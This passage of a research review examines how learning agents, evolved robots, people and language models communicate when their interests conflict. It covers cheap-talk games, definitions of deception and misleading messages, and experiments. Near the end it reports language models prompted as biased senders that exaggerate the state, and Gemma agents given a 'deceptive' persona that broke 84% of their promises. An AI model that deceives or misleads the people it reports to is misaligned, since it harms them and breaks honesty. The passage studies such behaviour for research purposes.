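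Instant adaptation alone wouldn't stop a code from settling, since the best-response process that Gordon and colleagues studied converges. The receiver in that process links unused messages to the ends of the scale instead of the middle, so whether a code settles can depend on how the receiver interprets unused messages.

The rotation is probably not just noise from a learning rate that never falls, because the simulations without a bias used the same rate and all converged.

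### Both agents gain from the rotation

Calvano and colleagues simulated two levels of bias, 0.1 and 0.2. At both levels, the sender and the receiver did better on average than in the best equilibrium, even though the sender was always trying to exaggerate and the receiver discounted the exaggerations.

The sender's and receiver's interests coincide here because their average losses differ by $b^2$ even outside equilibrium, whatever code the sender uses. The receiver always chooses the average state for each message, so its errors cancel out across states. Exaggeration may help the sender in one state for a while, but it cannot raise the receiver's actions on average. The sender can therefore lower its average loss only by conveying more useful information, which lowers the receiver's average loss by the same amount.

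In equilibrium, states must share messages widely enough that the sender never gains by sending a different one. The rotating code doesn't have to meet this requirement. Below the cutoff, only a few states share each message at any moment, so the code stays close to full revelation, and the receiver keeps up with every change. Continued learning therefore gives the sender part of what it would gain, relative to the best equilibrium, by committing to honesty.

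The receiver has this advantage only if it knows the current code. A receiver that had learned an outdated code would take the wrong actions, and the simple relationship between the two losses would no longer hold.

### Why one code settles and the other rotates

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 6, or 21 in the earlier version | 21 |
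| Receiver | Q-learner with a fixed list of actions | Best response to the sender's current strategy |
| Exploration | Fades to nothing | Falls to a low level and stays there |
| Outcome with a substantial bias | Settles, with six states nearly always at or near an equilibrium | Keeps rotating |
| Payoffs compared with the best equilibrium | About equal or lower with 6 states, often higher with 21 | Higher |

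The number of states can't explain the disagreement about convergence, because the theorem by Calvano and colleagues holds for six states as well as for 21. But it seems to affect how close learners get to equilibrium. Within their own design, Condorelli and Furlan found more noise with nine states than with six. Like the rotating learners, their 21-state learners did better than the best equilibrium without quite best-responding.

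Exploration is the most likely cause. When it fades to nothing, senders stop trying the spare messages, even by accident, and the receiver's table keeps the last answer it had for them. In the 1-2-3 grouping, the sender in state 0.4 would never learn that an unused message might get an answer of 0.5. Condorelli and Furlan observed that their receivers answered spare messages in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them, which fits this account. But neither group compared fading and persistent exploration in the same agents with everything else the same, so this remains a conjecture.

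Fading exploration might also freeze a code that is still rotating. That could explain why the final strategies in the 21-state runs were more informative than any equilibrium. It doesn't explain the six-state results, because those runs nearly always ended at or near an equilibrium, and a rotating code frozen partway would rarely be an exact equilibrium.

Calvano and colleagues proved that their results also hold for a receiver that learns gradually rather than instantly, as long as its learning eventually becomes far faster than the sender's. The proof doesn't cover two agents that learn at similar speeds. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would become less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, and that the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling.

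Condorelli and Furlan's simulations offer a little evidence against the most pessimistic version of that conjecture. Both agents used the same learning rate, but the receiver's table had 66 entries and the sender's had 36, so under random play the receiver updated each entry only about half as often. The agents still learned informative codes. However, the difference in speed was small and their exploration faded, so the conjecture could still be right about a receiver that learns much more slowly than the sender.

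To separate these explanations, an experimenter could take Condorelli and Furlan's six-state learners at a bias of 0.12, let them settle on 1-2-3, and then make the sender choose a random message once in every thousand rounds. If persistent exploration is enough to cause the rotation, the sender in state 0.4 should eventually leave its group. If the code persists, the receiver's way of learning must matter too. Biases above 0.3 would provide another test, because Condorelli and Furlan's learners babble there, while the theorem implies that babbling would not last with persistent exploration and a fast receiver.

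### When slower exploration helps and when it hurts

Calvano and colleagues found that whether agents learn better by exploring for longer depends on the bias, although experimenters often assume that they do. Without a bias, lowering the temperature very slowly to a very low level nearly always allowed the sender to escape the groupings formed in the early rounds and reach full revelation. With a bias, lowering the temperature more slowly eventually reduced the sender's payoff. The receiver presumably did worse too, since its average loss moves with the sender's in this model. They rescaled each payoff curve to run from 0 to 1, so the published curves show the direction of the effect but not its size.

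Condorelli and Furlan's learners came closer to the best equilibrium when exploration faded more slowly. Their six-state learners fell short of full revelation at biases below 0.1, so coming closer meant exchanging more information. At intermediate biases, coming closer meant exchanging less for the 21-state learners, because they had exchanged more information than the best equilibrium. Both effects run in the same direction as those Calvano and colleagues found on either side of their threshold, although the two studies seem to conflict at first.

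Someone who sets up such a system without knowing whether the agents' interests conflict therefore has no safe choice. Slow exploration gives the best code if their interests align, but if they conflict, it can remove much of the rotating code's advantage over equilibrium.

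## When messages mislead, and when they inform despite conflict

In the rotating code, the sender always tried to exaggerate, yet both agents earned more than in the best equilibrium, so untrue messages don't always harm the receiver. Whether conflict leads learners to mislead each other depends on what counts as misleading and how quickly the receiver notices that a code has changed.

### False, exaggerated, vague and misleading messages

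Suppose a project needs 0.50 and the department head wants 0.08 more than it needs. If both sides read numbers literally, a report of 0.58 is false. But if every head exaggerates by 0.08 and the finance office knows it, the office can subtract 0.08 from each report and learn exactly what the project needs. A report that the need is "above 0.35" is true but vague, so the office learns the need less precisely.

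A message is misleading if acting on it leaves the receiver worse off than ignoring it, averaged over the states in which the sender uses it, and the sender gains as a result. An office that believes the report of 0.58 grants 0.08 too much. If it had ignored the report, it would have granted 0.50, the right amount, so the report is misleading.

An office that naively believes every report may still do well overall. Its average loss is 0.0064, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the reports and always grants 0.50. Believing every report becomes worse than ignoring them only when heads exaggerate by more than about 0.29 (assuming that grants can go above 1). A code can therefore be well worth reading even if some of its messages mislead.

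Falsehood is harder to define for learned symbols, which have no dictionary meaning. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, argue that false content requires a richer notion of content than information theory provides. If a sender that used x only in state A starts using it in state B too, x becomes weaker evidence for A. An experimenter can call the new use false only by comparing it with an earlier code. The definition of misleading avoids this problem because it refers only to rewards.

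### Skyrms's account of deception

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that doesn't require the sender to have intentions, so it can apply to bacteria and simple programs. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that, under this definition, a message is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each player would have earned if the receiver had known the state.

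One of Skyrms's games has three equally likely states. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

| State | Act A1 | Act A2 | Act A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the sender uses x in states 1 and 2, and y in state 3. After x, the receiver's best act is A3, which earns it 8, while A1 and A2 would each earn 5 on average. When the true state is 2, sending x is deception by Skyrms's definition. It raises the probability of state 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and the sender earns 10 instead of the 2 it would get from a fully informed receiver, while the receiver earns 8 instead of 10.

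Fallis and Lewis illustrate their objection with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even for the wrong cup, but you have learned something true and nobody has misled you. The message x changes the probabilities in the same way. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) also argues that such signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than it could have been. The rewards support this objection, since the receiver earns 8.7 on average with this code, but would choose A2 and earn 6.7 without messages.

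They also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In another of their examples, a misleading message earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But a different message, already in use, would earn it 12. A sender that learned from reward would gradually stop sending the misleading message, so its use could be an accident. For a learning agent, the relevant comparison is with what the other messages it could send would earn.

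Fallis and Lewis still accept that deception means benefiting from a misleading message, and they argue that it can occur in equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the game above, the sender uses x 7/9 of the time in state 1 and 2/9 of the time in state 2, uses z otherwise in those two states, and uses y in state 3. The receiver answers both x and z with A3. Sending x in state 2 lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, and neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

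This message makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate on that occasion, but the receiver still earns 8.7 on average, so the message isn't misleading by the reward-based definition. Both definitions are reasonable, but the reward-based one is more useful for predicting what learners will do, because a receiver that loses nothing by listening has no reason to stop.

### Why an informed receiver cannot lose on average

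If the receiver knows how the sender behaves, reading the messages can't lower its average reward, however hostile the sender is. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $\sigma(m\mid s)$ the probability that the sender sends message $m$ in that state. Then

$$\sum_m \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,\sigma(m\mid s)\,u_R(a,s)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u_R(a,s).$$

On the left, the receiver chooses the best action for each message, while on the right it ignores the messages and takes one action throughout. Choosing separately can't do worse, because the receiver could still choose that same action every time.

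The argument has four premises:

- The receiver knows how common each state is and how often the sender uses each message in each state.
- This knowledge is up to date and describes the particular sender it faces.
- The receiver takes the action that is best for its own payoff, given what it knows.
- Listening is free and doesn't affect how the sender behaves.

This is only true on average: a poker player who knows exactly how often an opponent bluffs will still fold some winning hands.

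### From an honest code to babbling

Learning agents usually start without the knowledge that the argument requires. Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. The receiver earns 1 for guessing correctly which it is. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver guesses "good", whatever the truth. Suppose also that the two have somehow begun with an honest code, and that the sender then starts to call a share $q$ of the bad products good:

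| Share of bad products called good ($q$) | Share of "good" messages that are true | Receiver's reward if it trusts | Receiver's reward if it ignores | Sender's reward if the receiver trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The receiver does at least as well by believing the sender as by ignoring it until $q$ exceeds $3/7$, or about 0.43. If the sender could stop there, it would earn 0.60 indefinitely. But calling a bad product good earns the sender 1 every time and telling the truth earns it 0, so a learning sender lies more often until it always says "good". A receiver that still trusts it then earns 0.30, when it could earn 0.70 by ignoring the message and always guessing "bad".

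Once the receiver has learned to do that, the sender earns 0 from every message, so its choices drift and the result is babbling. As in the second version of Sally's game, messages don't change the receiver's guess in any equilibrium.

Fallis and Lewis describe a similar change in fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry was new, the signal made a mate seem much more likely than a predator, so it misled males. At equilibrium, the signal raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator without changing their ratio. Fallis and Lewis conclude that it no longer misleads males, although predators still use it to catch them.

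### Slow updating, fixed trust and mixed populations

The length of the misleading stage depends on how the receiver explores. Suppose the receiver is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1. While the sender was honest, the receiver learned that after a "good" message, guessing "good" earns 1 and guessing "bad" earns 0. The sender then switches to always saying "good". The receiver's estimated reward for guessing "good" after that message falls to about 0.44 after 15 rounds and levels off near 0.30.

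The receiver still won't change its guess until its estimate for "bad", which starts at 0, rises above 0.30. If every reward equalled its average of 0.70, this would take six tries. A receiver that tries "bad" in only 5% of rounds needs about 120 rounds to try it six times. Until then, it loses 0.4 points a round by trusting the message, or about 45 points in total.

If exploration has already stopped, the receiver never makes those six tries. It keeps comparing 0.30 with an outdated estimate of 0, so it keeps trusting the sender. Fading exploration, which made Condorelli and Furlan's learners settle, would make this mistake permanent. This could be why, when lower states were more common, their receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, although nobody has checked.

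A sender can also keep misleading a receiver that cannot respond to its losses, or has a reason not to, for as long as that condition lasts. For example, an experimenter may have frozen the receiver's strategy after training it with an honest partner. The receiver's training reward may also include a bonus for reacting to messages, as it did for the players in Orzan and colleagues' public-goods game.

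Misleading messages can also last when the receiver meets many senders and can't tell them apart. Fallis and Lewis discuss a proposal by Gregory McWhirter, who defines deception as an individual's misuse of a signal that the population as a whole uses differently. In the product example, suppose 80% of senders are honest and 20% always say "good". A receiver who trusts every message earns 1 with an honest sender and 0.30 with a dishonest one, for an average of 0.86. Ignoring every message would earn it only 0.70, so it should keep trusting, even though it would do better to ignore the dishonest senders if it could identify them.

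Trust breaks down once more than 3/7 of the senders are dishonest. If every sender learns from the same selfish reward, the honest ones will soon learn that lying earns more reward, and the dishonest share will exceed 3/7. A mix of honest and dishonest senders lasts only if some have a different reason to be honest, like the prosocial members of the negotiating communities that Cao and colleagues trained.

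The sender can also adapt too slowly. On the circle, some poorly trained senders kept revealing their targets to receivers that exploited the information.

### Information between opponents that never settle

*Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (Elliott Wagner, 2012) showed that messages can keep carrying information even in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The payoffs resemble those of rock–paper–scissors, and the choice of message does not directly affect them. Populations of senders and receivers adjust by the replicator dynamic, in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. The populations move chaotically and never reach an equilibrium, where messages would be meaningless. Along the way, the messages partly reveal the state.

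A simpler game from *When Less is More* (2025) makes the mechanism easier to follow. The sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and the receiver believes the report or disbelieves it. The receiver gains when it ends up with the right answer, and the sender gains when it doesn't. Suppose every gain or loss is 1 and both populations follow the replicator dynamic. They then go round in a loop:

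| Most senders | Most receivers | Who is gaining | What spreads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Believe | Receivers | Lying |
| Lie | Believe | Senders | Disbelief |
| Lie | Disbelieve | Receivers | Truth-telling |
| Tell the truth | Disbelieve | Senders | Belief |

When 80% of the senders tell the truth, a report carries 0.28 bits of information about the coin, out of a possible 1. It carries just as much when 80% of them lie, since a receiver that knew this could reverse every report. The information disappears only when the senders are evenly split.

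None of this information benefits the receivers in the long run, because they lose as much while they lag behind the current code as they gain while they read it correctly. Believers and disbelievers each spread at a rate equal to the difference between their own payoff and the average receiver's. Each group's share is the same at the end of a loop as at the start, so over the whole loop each group earns the average. A disbeliever always earns the opposite of what a believer earns, so that average must be 0, the same as under babbling.

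This kind of information transfer is also fragile. If a small share of senders and receivers switch strategy at random, the loop in the coin game becomes a spiral that ends with both populations evenly split, and the reports then carry no information. Such mutation had the same effect in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's games with completely opposed rankings. Wagner's result shows that messages can carry information even when interests are opposed, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting code between two networks that keep exploring.

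### Robots that compete for food

Floreano, Mitri and Keller's physics-based robot simulations show how selection acts on a signal that is at first informative by accident. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. The arena was the one described earlier, except that up to eight robots could feed at once.

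The experimenters varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times, with a matching set of control runs in which the robots couldn't emit blue light.

In three of the combinations, robots with lights found food more efficiently than the controls. Among clones under colony selection, 12 of the 20 runs evolved a light that meant food and eight evolved one that meant poison. The food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197. Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when whole colonies competed, so the robots didn't have to be kin as long as they had some way to benefit from their neighbours' success.

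The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection. They tended to light up when they were far from the food, and their colonies did worse than the controls without lights. In 17 of the 20 runs, the robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signaling. They suggest that the attraction evolved early, when robots emitted light at random and most of the light came from the crowd around the food. Robots then evolved to use light to lure competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if selection were slowly acting against robots that followed the misleading light.

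Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process more closely in unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured information on a scale from 0 to 1, using nearly the same index as in the relatedness experiment. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, while the light was still a by-product of crowding. It then fell steeply until about generation 46 as robots evolved to emit less light near the food. It never reached 0, and the robots remained slightly attracted to the light until the end of the experiment.

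Selection against revealing the food weakens as the light becomes less informative. Other robots respond to the light less, so a robot that lights up beside the food attracts fewer competitors and loses less. Selection eventually becomes too weak to remove the remaining information. This weak selection also allowed behaviour to vary widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time, and about a third were repelled by blue light instead of attracted to it.

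Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250, to test whether mutation was maintaining the remaining information. Robots then emitted light near the food a third less often, but they were better at finding the food and gathered there more. The two effects offset each other, and the amount of information didn't change significantly.

It is unclear whether the leftover information misled the robots or helped them a little. The index measures only predictability, so a light that always pointed directly away from the food would score 1, just like one that always pointed towards it. The lower colony performance in the 2007 experiment suggests harm. But in the 2009 experiment the attraction lasted for more than 450 generations, which suggests that following the light did the robots little harm or even helped them slightly.

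In the 2011 experiment with five levels of relatedness, Mitri and colleagues found that signals were more reliable when robots were more closely related. More closely related robots also emitted more light near the food (a correlation of 0.46) and less near the poison (−0.49). Adding a small penalty for emitting light left the relationship between relatedness and reliability much the same.

These robots inherited their strategies, so a robot that followed a bad signal couldn't learn to distrust it during its lifetime. A misleading stage would therefore probably last longer than it would between two reinforcement learners. Still, as in the product example, the signal was informative at first, then misleading, and finally carried very little information.

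### People who have a reason to lie

When the penalty for lying is too small to deter it completely, theory predicts partial honesty. In the product example, suppose that calling a bad product good lowers the sender's payoff by 0.6, while honest messages carry no penalty. If the receiver always believed "good", a liar would still gain 0.4, so full honesty can't last. If the receiver never believed it, no one would accept the penalty for lying, and the message would become trustworthy again.

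The equilibrium is in between. The sender calls 3/7 of the bad products good, so half of the "good" messages are true and the receiver is indifferent about believing them. The receiver believes them 60% of the time, so lying gains the sender nothing on average. Economists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Its messages remove 32% of the uncertainty about the product, but the receiver's average reward is still 0.70, the same as if it ignored them.

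Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015), in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, tested whether people reach such partly informative outcomes. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's assumption that speakers try to make themselves understood. According to Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, one group played a game with conflicting interests and a hybrid equilibrium, while a control group played one in which shared interests allowed full honesty. Rubin and colleagues found that people learned to communicate despite the conflict. The published version, *Communication without common interest*, describes the result as partial communication, as the theory predicts.

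This is good evidence that partial conflict doesn't prevent people from learning an informative code, but it isn't evidence about cheap talk. In the product example, the share of "good" messages that the receiver believes falls to 0 as the cost of lying falls to 0. Számadó and colleagues add that comparing a hybrid treatment with a single control can't show which feature of the costs produced the honesty.

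An experiment with 196 students tested whether honesty depends more on the extra cost of lying or on what honest senders pay. Senders wanted a resource worth 1,200 Hungarian forints, which receivers wanted to give only to high-quality senders. In some treatments, switching to the stronger signal cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders only 200. This difference affected honesty much more than the amount honest senders paid. Honesty was very high even when high-quality senders received money for sending the strong signal. Honest messages can therefore be free or even profitable to send, as long as lying costs more than it earns.

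Cheap talk experiments suggest that people exaggerate but still convey more information than equilibrium theory predicts. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, notes both patterns in earlier studies, which also mostly agree that greater conflict reduces information. Woon suspected that restricting people to numbers encouraged the exaggeration, but found that both patterns persisted when people could write in ordinary language.

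### Lies, noise or partial information

Greater conflict tends to make messages less informative, but not necessarily misleading. When the sender's preferred action differs slightly from the receiver's along a line, messages usually carry partial information. When the difference is large, they usually become noise or a code that keeps changing. Messages mislead mainly while the receiver still trusts them because an earlier code was better. They can keep misleading if the receiver can't relearn, or if enough other senders remain honest.

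Milder conflict can make this stage last longer. If the product is good with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3, the sender and the receiver want the same guess more often. When the sender always says "good", a receiver that trusts it now earns 0.45, and one that ignores it earns 0.55. Under the same assumptions as before, the Q-learner needs 17 tries instead of six to learn that "bad" is the better guess, or about 340 rounds instead of 120. It loses only 0.1 instead of 0.4 in each round of misplaced trust, so its total loss is somewhat smaller, but the sender misleads it for almost three times as long.

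## Language models told to serve a conflicting goal

A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can already write English, whereas the learners in the earlier games started with meaningless symbols. It can write "the project needs 0.50", which any reader can understand. Experimenters also usually create the conflict by describing it in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, so a bias of 0.12 is only part of the prompt's description of the goal.

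These experiments therefore test whether a stated incentive changes how much a model reveals, which is a narrower question than what agents learn from conflicting rewards. So far, describing a conflict to a model has usually had much less effect than telling it outright to deceive.

### The Crawford–Sobel game in a prompt

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's role. In each prompt, they gave the model a state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message. They tested five biases from 0 to 0.12, using the same 200 random states for each. Four models, including GPT-4o, answer directly. The other four, including GPT-5.5, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Including follow-up experiments, the researchers logged 39,569 calls to the models.

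The researchers used a decoder as the receiver instead of a language model. They fitted it after collecting the messages, usually as a regression that predicts the state from the number in the message, and treated its prediction as the receiver's action. They tested it only on messages they had not used to fit it. The decoder thus serves as a receiver already adapted to how this sender behaves at this bias, much like the instantly adapting receiver of Calvano and colleagues.

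At $b = 0$, the normalised mutual information was 0.996. At the positive biases, the models revealed far more than the most informative equilibrium allows:

| Bias $b$ | Information, models | Information, best equilibrium | Sender's median loss, models | Sender's loss, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
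| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The information figures exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the message format in 16% of its replies. Information fell as the bias rose, as theory predicts, but it stayed far above the equilibrium level. The largest bias was only about half of 0.25, the point at which babbling becomes the only equilibrium, so the experiment can't show whether the models would keep revealing the state where theory predicts uninformative messages.

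### The true state plus the bias

The models usually reported the true state plus the bias, so a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12 would give a message of 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum.

A receiver that knows the sender always exaggerates by the bias can subtract it and choose 0.50. The sender then gains nothing by exaggerating, because its loss is $b^2$, or 0.0144, the same as if it had honestly reported 0.50 and been believed. The models' median losses were close to $b^2$ at every bias.

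Consistently exaggerating more would not have helped the sender either, because the researchers fitted the decoder to whatever the sender did. Exaggerating more would have helped against a receiver with a fixed rule, which is why adding the bias is not an equilibrium. The models could not discover this because they sent each message in a separate call and never saw the receiver's action.

At $b = 0.12$, the models' median loss was about a third of the loss in the best equilibrium. A decoder that adapts to the sender's whole pattern of messages in effect commits the sender to its code, so the sender does best by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues recognise this and conclude that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague gave them a higher payoff. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models put honesty ahead of their stated payoff.

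A sender that always added $b$ would lose no information at any bias, so the drop to 0.815 must come from messages that didn't follow this pattern. Suppose a sender adds 0.12 in 85% of its messages and reports the truth in the rest. A receiver that can't tell which is which, and subtracts the average exaggeration, has an average loss of about 0.0018. This is close to the amount by which the median sender loss exceeded $b^2$ at this bias, though other kinds of inconsistency could have the same effect.

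The inconsistency did little harm to the receiver. The resulting loss is about 2% of the babbling loss, compared with 42% in the best equilibrium. The damage looks larger when measured by mutual information because that measure counts small errors that move the decoder's estimate into a neighboring bin.

### Requests for honesty or payoff

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used three versions of the prompt. The neutral version only described the game. Another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that it was an adviser and that accurate and honest communication was important. The messages carried almost the same amount of information under the payoff and honesty versions.

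The models still exaggerated under the honesty prompt. The 99.5% figure at a bias of 0.01 pools all three versions, so over 98% of the reports under the honesty prompt must also have been close to the state plus 0.01. This may be because the prompt still contained the sender's payoff formula and the models treated it as a rule for choosing the number to send.

### Ability and inclination

Perhaps the models didn't use the equilibrium intervals because they couldn't work them out. To test this, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scale into, but not where the boundaries are. They then checked how often a message named a correct interval containing the true state.

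With a hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced the equilibrium in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20–64%, and the models that answer directly almost never did. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without a hint, which suggests that they lacked the inclination more than the ability.

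Following the hint usually hurt the sender. Its loss was higher with the hint than without it in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect when the decoder rewards full revelation.

It is less clear whether the models worked out the intervals themselves. The formula for the boundaries is standard and very likely appeared in their training data. As a control, the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, two more than the maximum at each bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode this hint in 9–35% of its messages and named an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages at any bias. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false hint, using labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint could come from either calculation or a memorised formula.

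### The decoder error

The first analysis of the hint experiment gave the opposite result. Its decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to all of them. But with the hint, a model might write "Interval 7", give a range from 0.51 to 0.74, or state a single value such as 0.62. The decoder treated these as 7, 0.51 and 0.62 on the same scale.

At a bias of 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages contained the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium. But the decoder found only two groups and a normalised mutual information of 0.170. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six groups and a value of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

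No check inside the original analysis could have caught the mistake. The researchers confirmed the correction by searching the raw messages for stated intervals, without a fitted decoder. They also tried a decoder based only on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It couldn't recover the value of a written number, and it made almost complete revelation look like near-babbling. A probe classifier can fail in the same way on a learned code, and the experimenter then has no plain text to check it against.

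### People also reveal more than equilibrium predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students in Los Angeles. (The journal version is *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006).) The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the sender wanted an action $d$ higher than the receiver did. No two students met more than once. The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium:

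| Gap $d$ | State–message correlation, predicted | Actual | State–action correlation, predicted | Actual | Receiver's payoff, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the gap widened, but at the three larger gaps they were more informative than they could be in equilibrium. The receivers did not fully use this information. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium, even though the messages followed it more closely.

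The reason is probably that senders followed different rules. Some told the truth. Others, whom Cai and Wang call liars, named the state plus the gap, as the language models did. Some receivers believed what they read, while "inverters" subtracted the gap. With a gap of 4, a liar in state 1 and an honest sender in state 5 both send "5". In the experiment, this message came from state 1 in 44% of cases and from state 5 in 29%. Receivers who can't tell the senders apart will often be wrong whether or not they subtract the gap. The language models' decoder had an easier task because the researchers fitted it separately to each model, bias and prompt.

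With a gap of 4, receivers earned 65.8 on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 under babbling. On these averages, the messages misled receivers in the reward-based sense. But part of the receivers' loss may come from simple errors, since they also fell 8 points short at a gap of 0.5, where honesty was an equilibrium.

Across these experiments, senders often tell receivers more than equilibrium predicts, according to a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017). Cai and Wang saw no clear learning even after 31 rounds. The game's complexity may be one reason senders reveal too much. *Cheap Talk Games* reports that Taiwanese subjects also did so, but came closer to equilibrium with three states than with five.

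A shared language may contribute as well. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a 1998 experiment in which people with identical interests had to develop a code from two messages with no agreed meaning. They built it gradually, as the reinforcement learners did, and their success rate rose from 48% in the first round, about what guessing would give, to 95% in the twentieth. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that senders did better without a code, groups were less likely to develop one, although the code was still an equilibrium.

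The human and language-model results cover different degrees of conflict. A bias of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to a gap of about 1 on the students' scale, but the students overcommunicated only at gaps of 1.2 or more. The coarser set of states also changes which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Both groups add the bias and reveal too much, but not necessarily for the same reason.

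### Promises about the next move

Players can also use cheap talk to announce what they intend to do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four repeated two-action games. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, to Harmony, in which one action is best for both players whatever the other does. In half the conditions, each agent sent one sentence before every move.

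Agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The drop was 46 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 44 in Harmony, so the effect hardly depended on whether interests conflicted. Messages also raised payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

However, this is weak evidence that the messages conveyed information. Qwen 2.5 alternated between the two actions throughout 92% of its runs without messages, so much of the improvement came from ending this strange pattern. The game also had no hidden state to report.

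To find out what the text contributed, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the latest message. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the chance of switching, compared with no message:

| Text shown to the agent | Qwen 2.5 | Falcon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 points | 4.4 points |
| The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 points | 5.4 points |
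| Unrelated text | 7.4 points | 4.8 points |

An agent's own words reduced its switching at least as much as its partner's words did, although its own words contained no new information about the partner's intentions. Content did matter to Qwen when the text was labeled as the partner's, since unrelated text with that label made switching more likely. But comparing only with a silent condition would have greatly overstated how much the agents learned from each other.

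Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the instructions. Copies of the model Gemma 3 played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The prompt gave each agent a hidden persona. A neutral agent had no motive except its own payoff, a benevolent one avoided taking advantage of its partner, and a deceptive one was told to mislead for its own benefit.

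| Persona | Information about the sender's next move | Promises to cooperate that the sender broke |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.50 bits | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.49 bits | 1.1% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 bits | 84% |

The neutral agents had the same payoffs as the deceptive ones and no instruction to be honest, yet their messages were as informative as those of the benevolent agents. They may still have been acting in their own interests, because an agent that breaks promises in a repeated game may lose its partner's cooperation.

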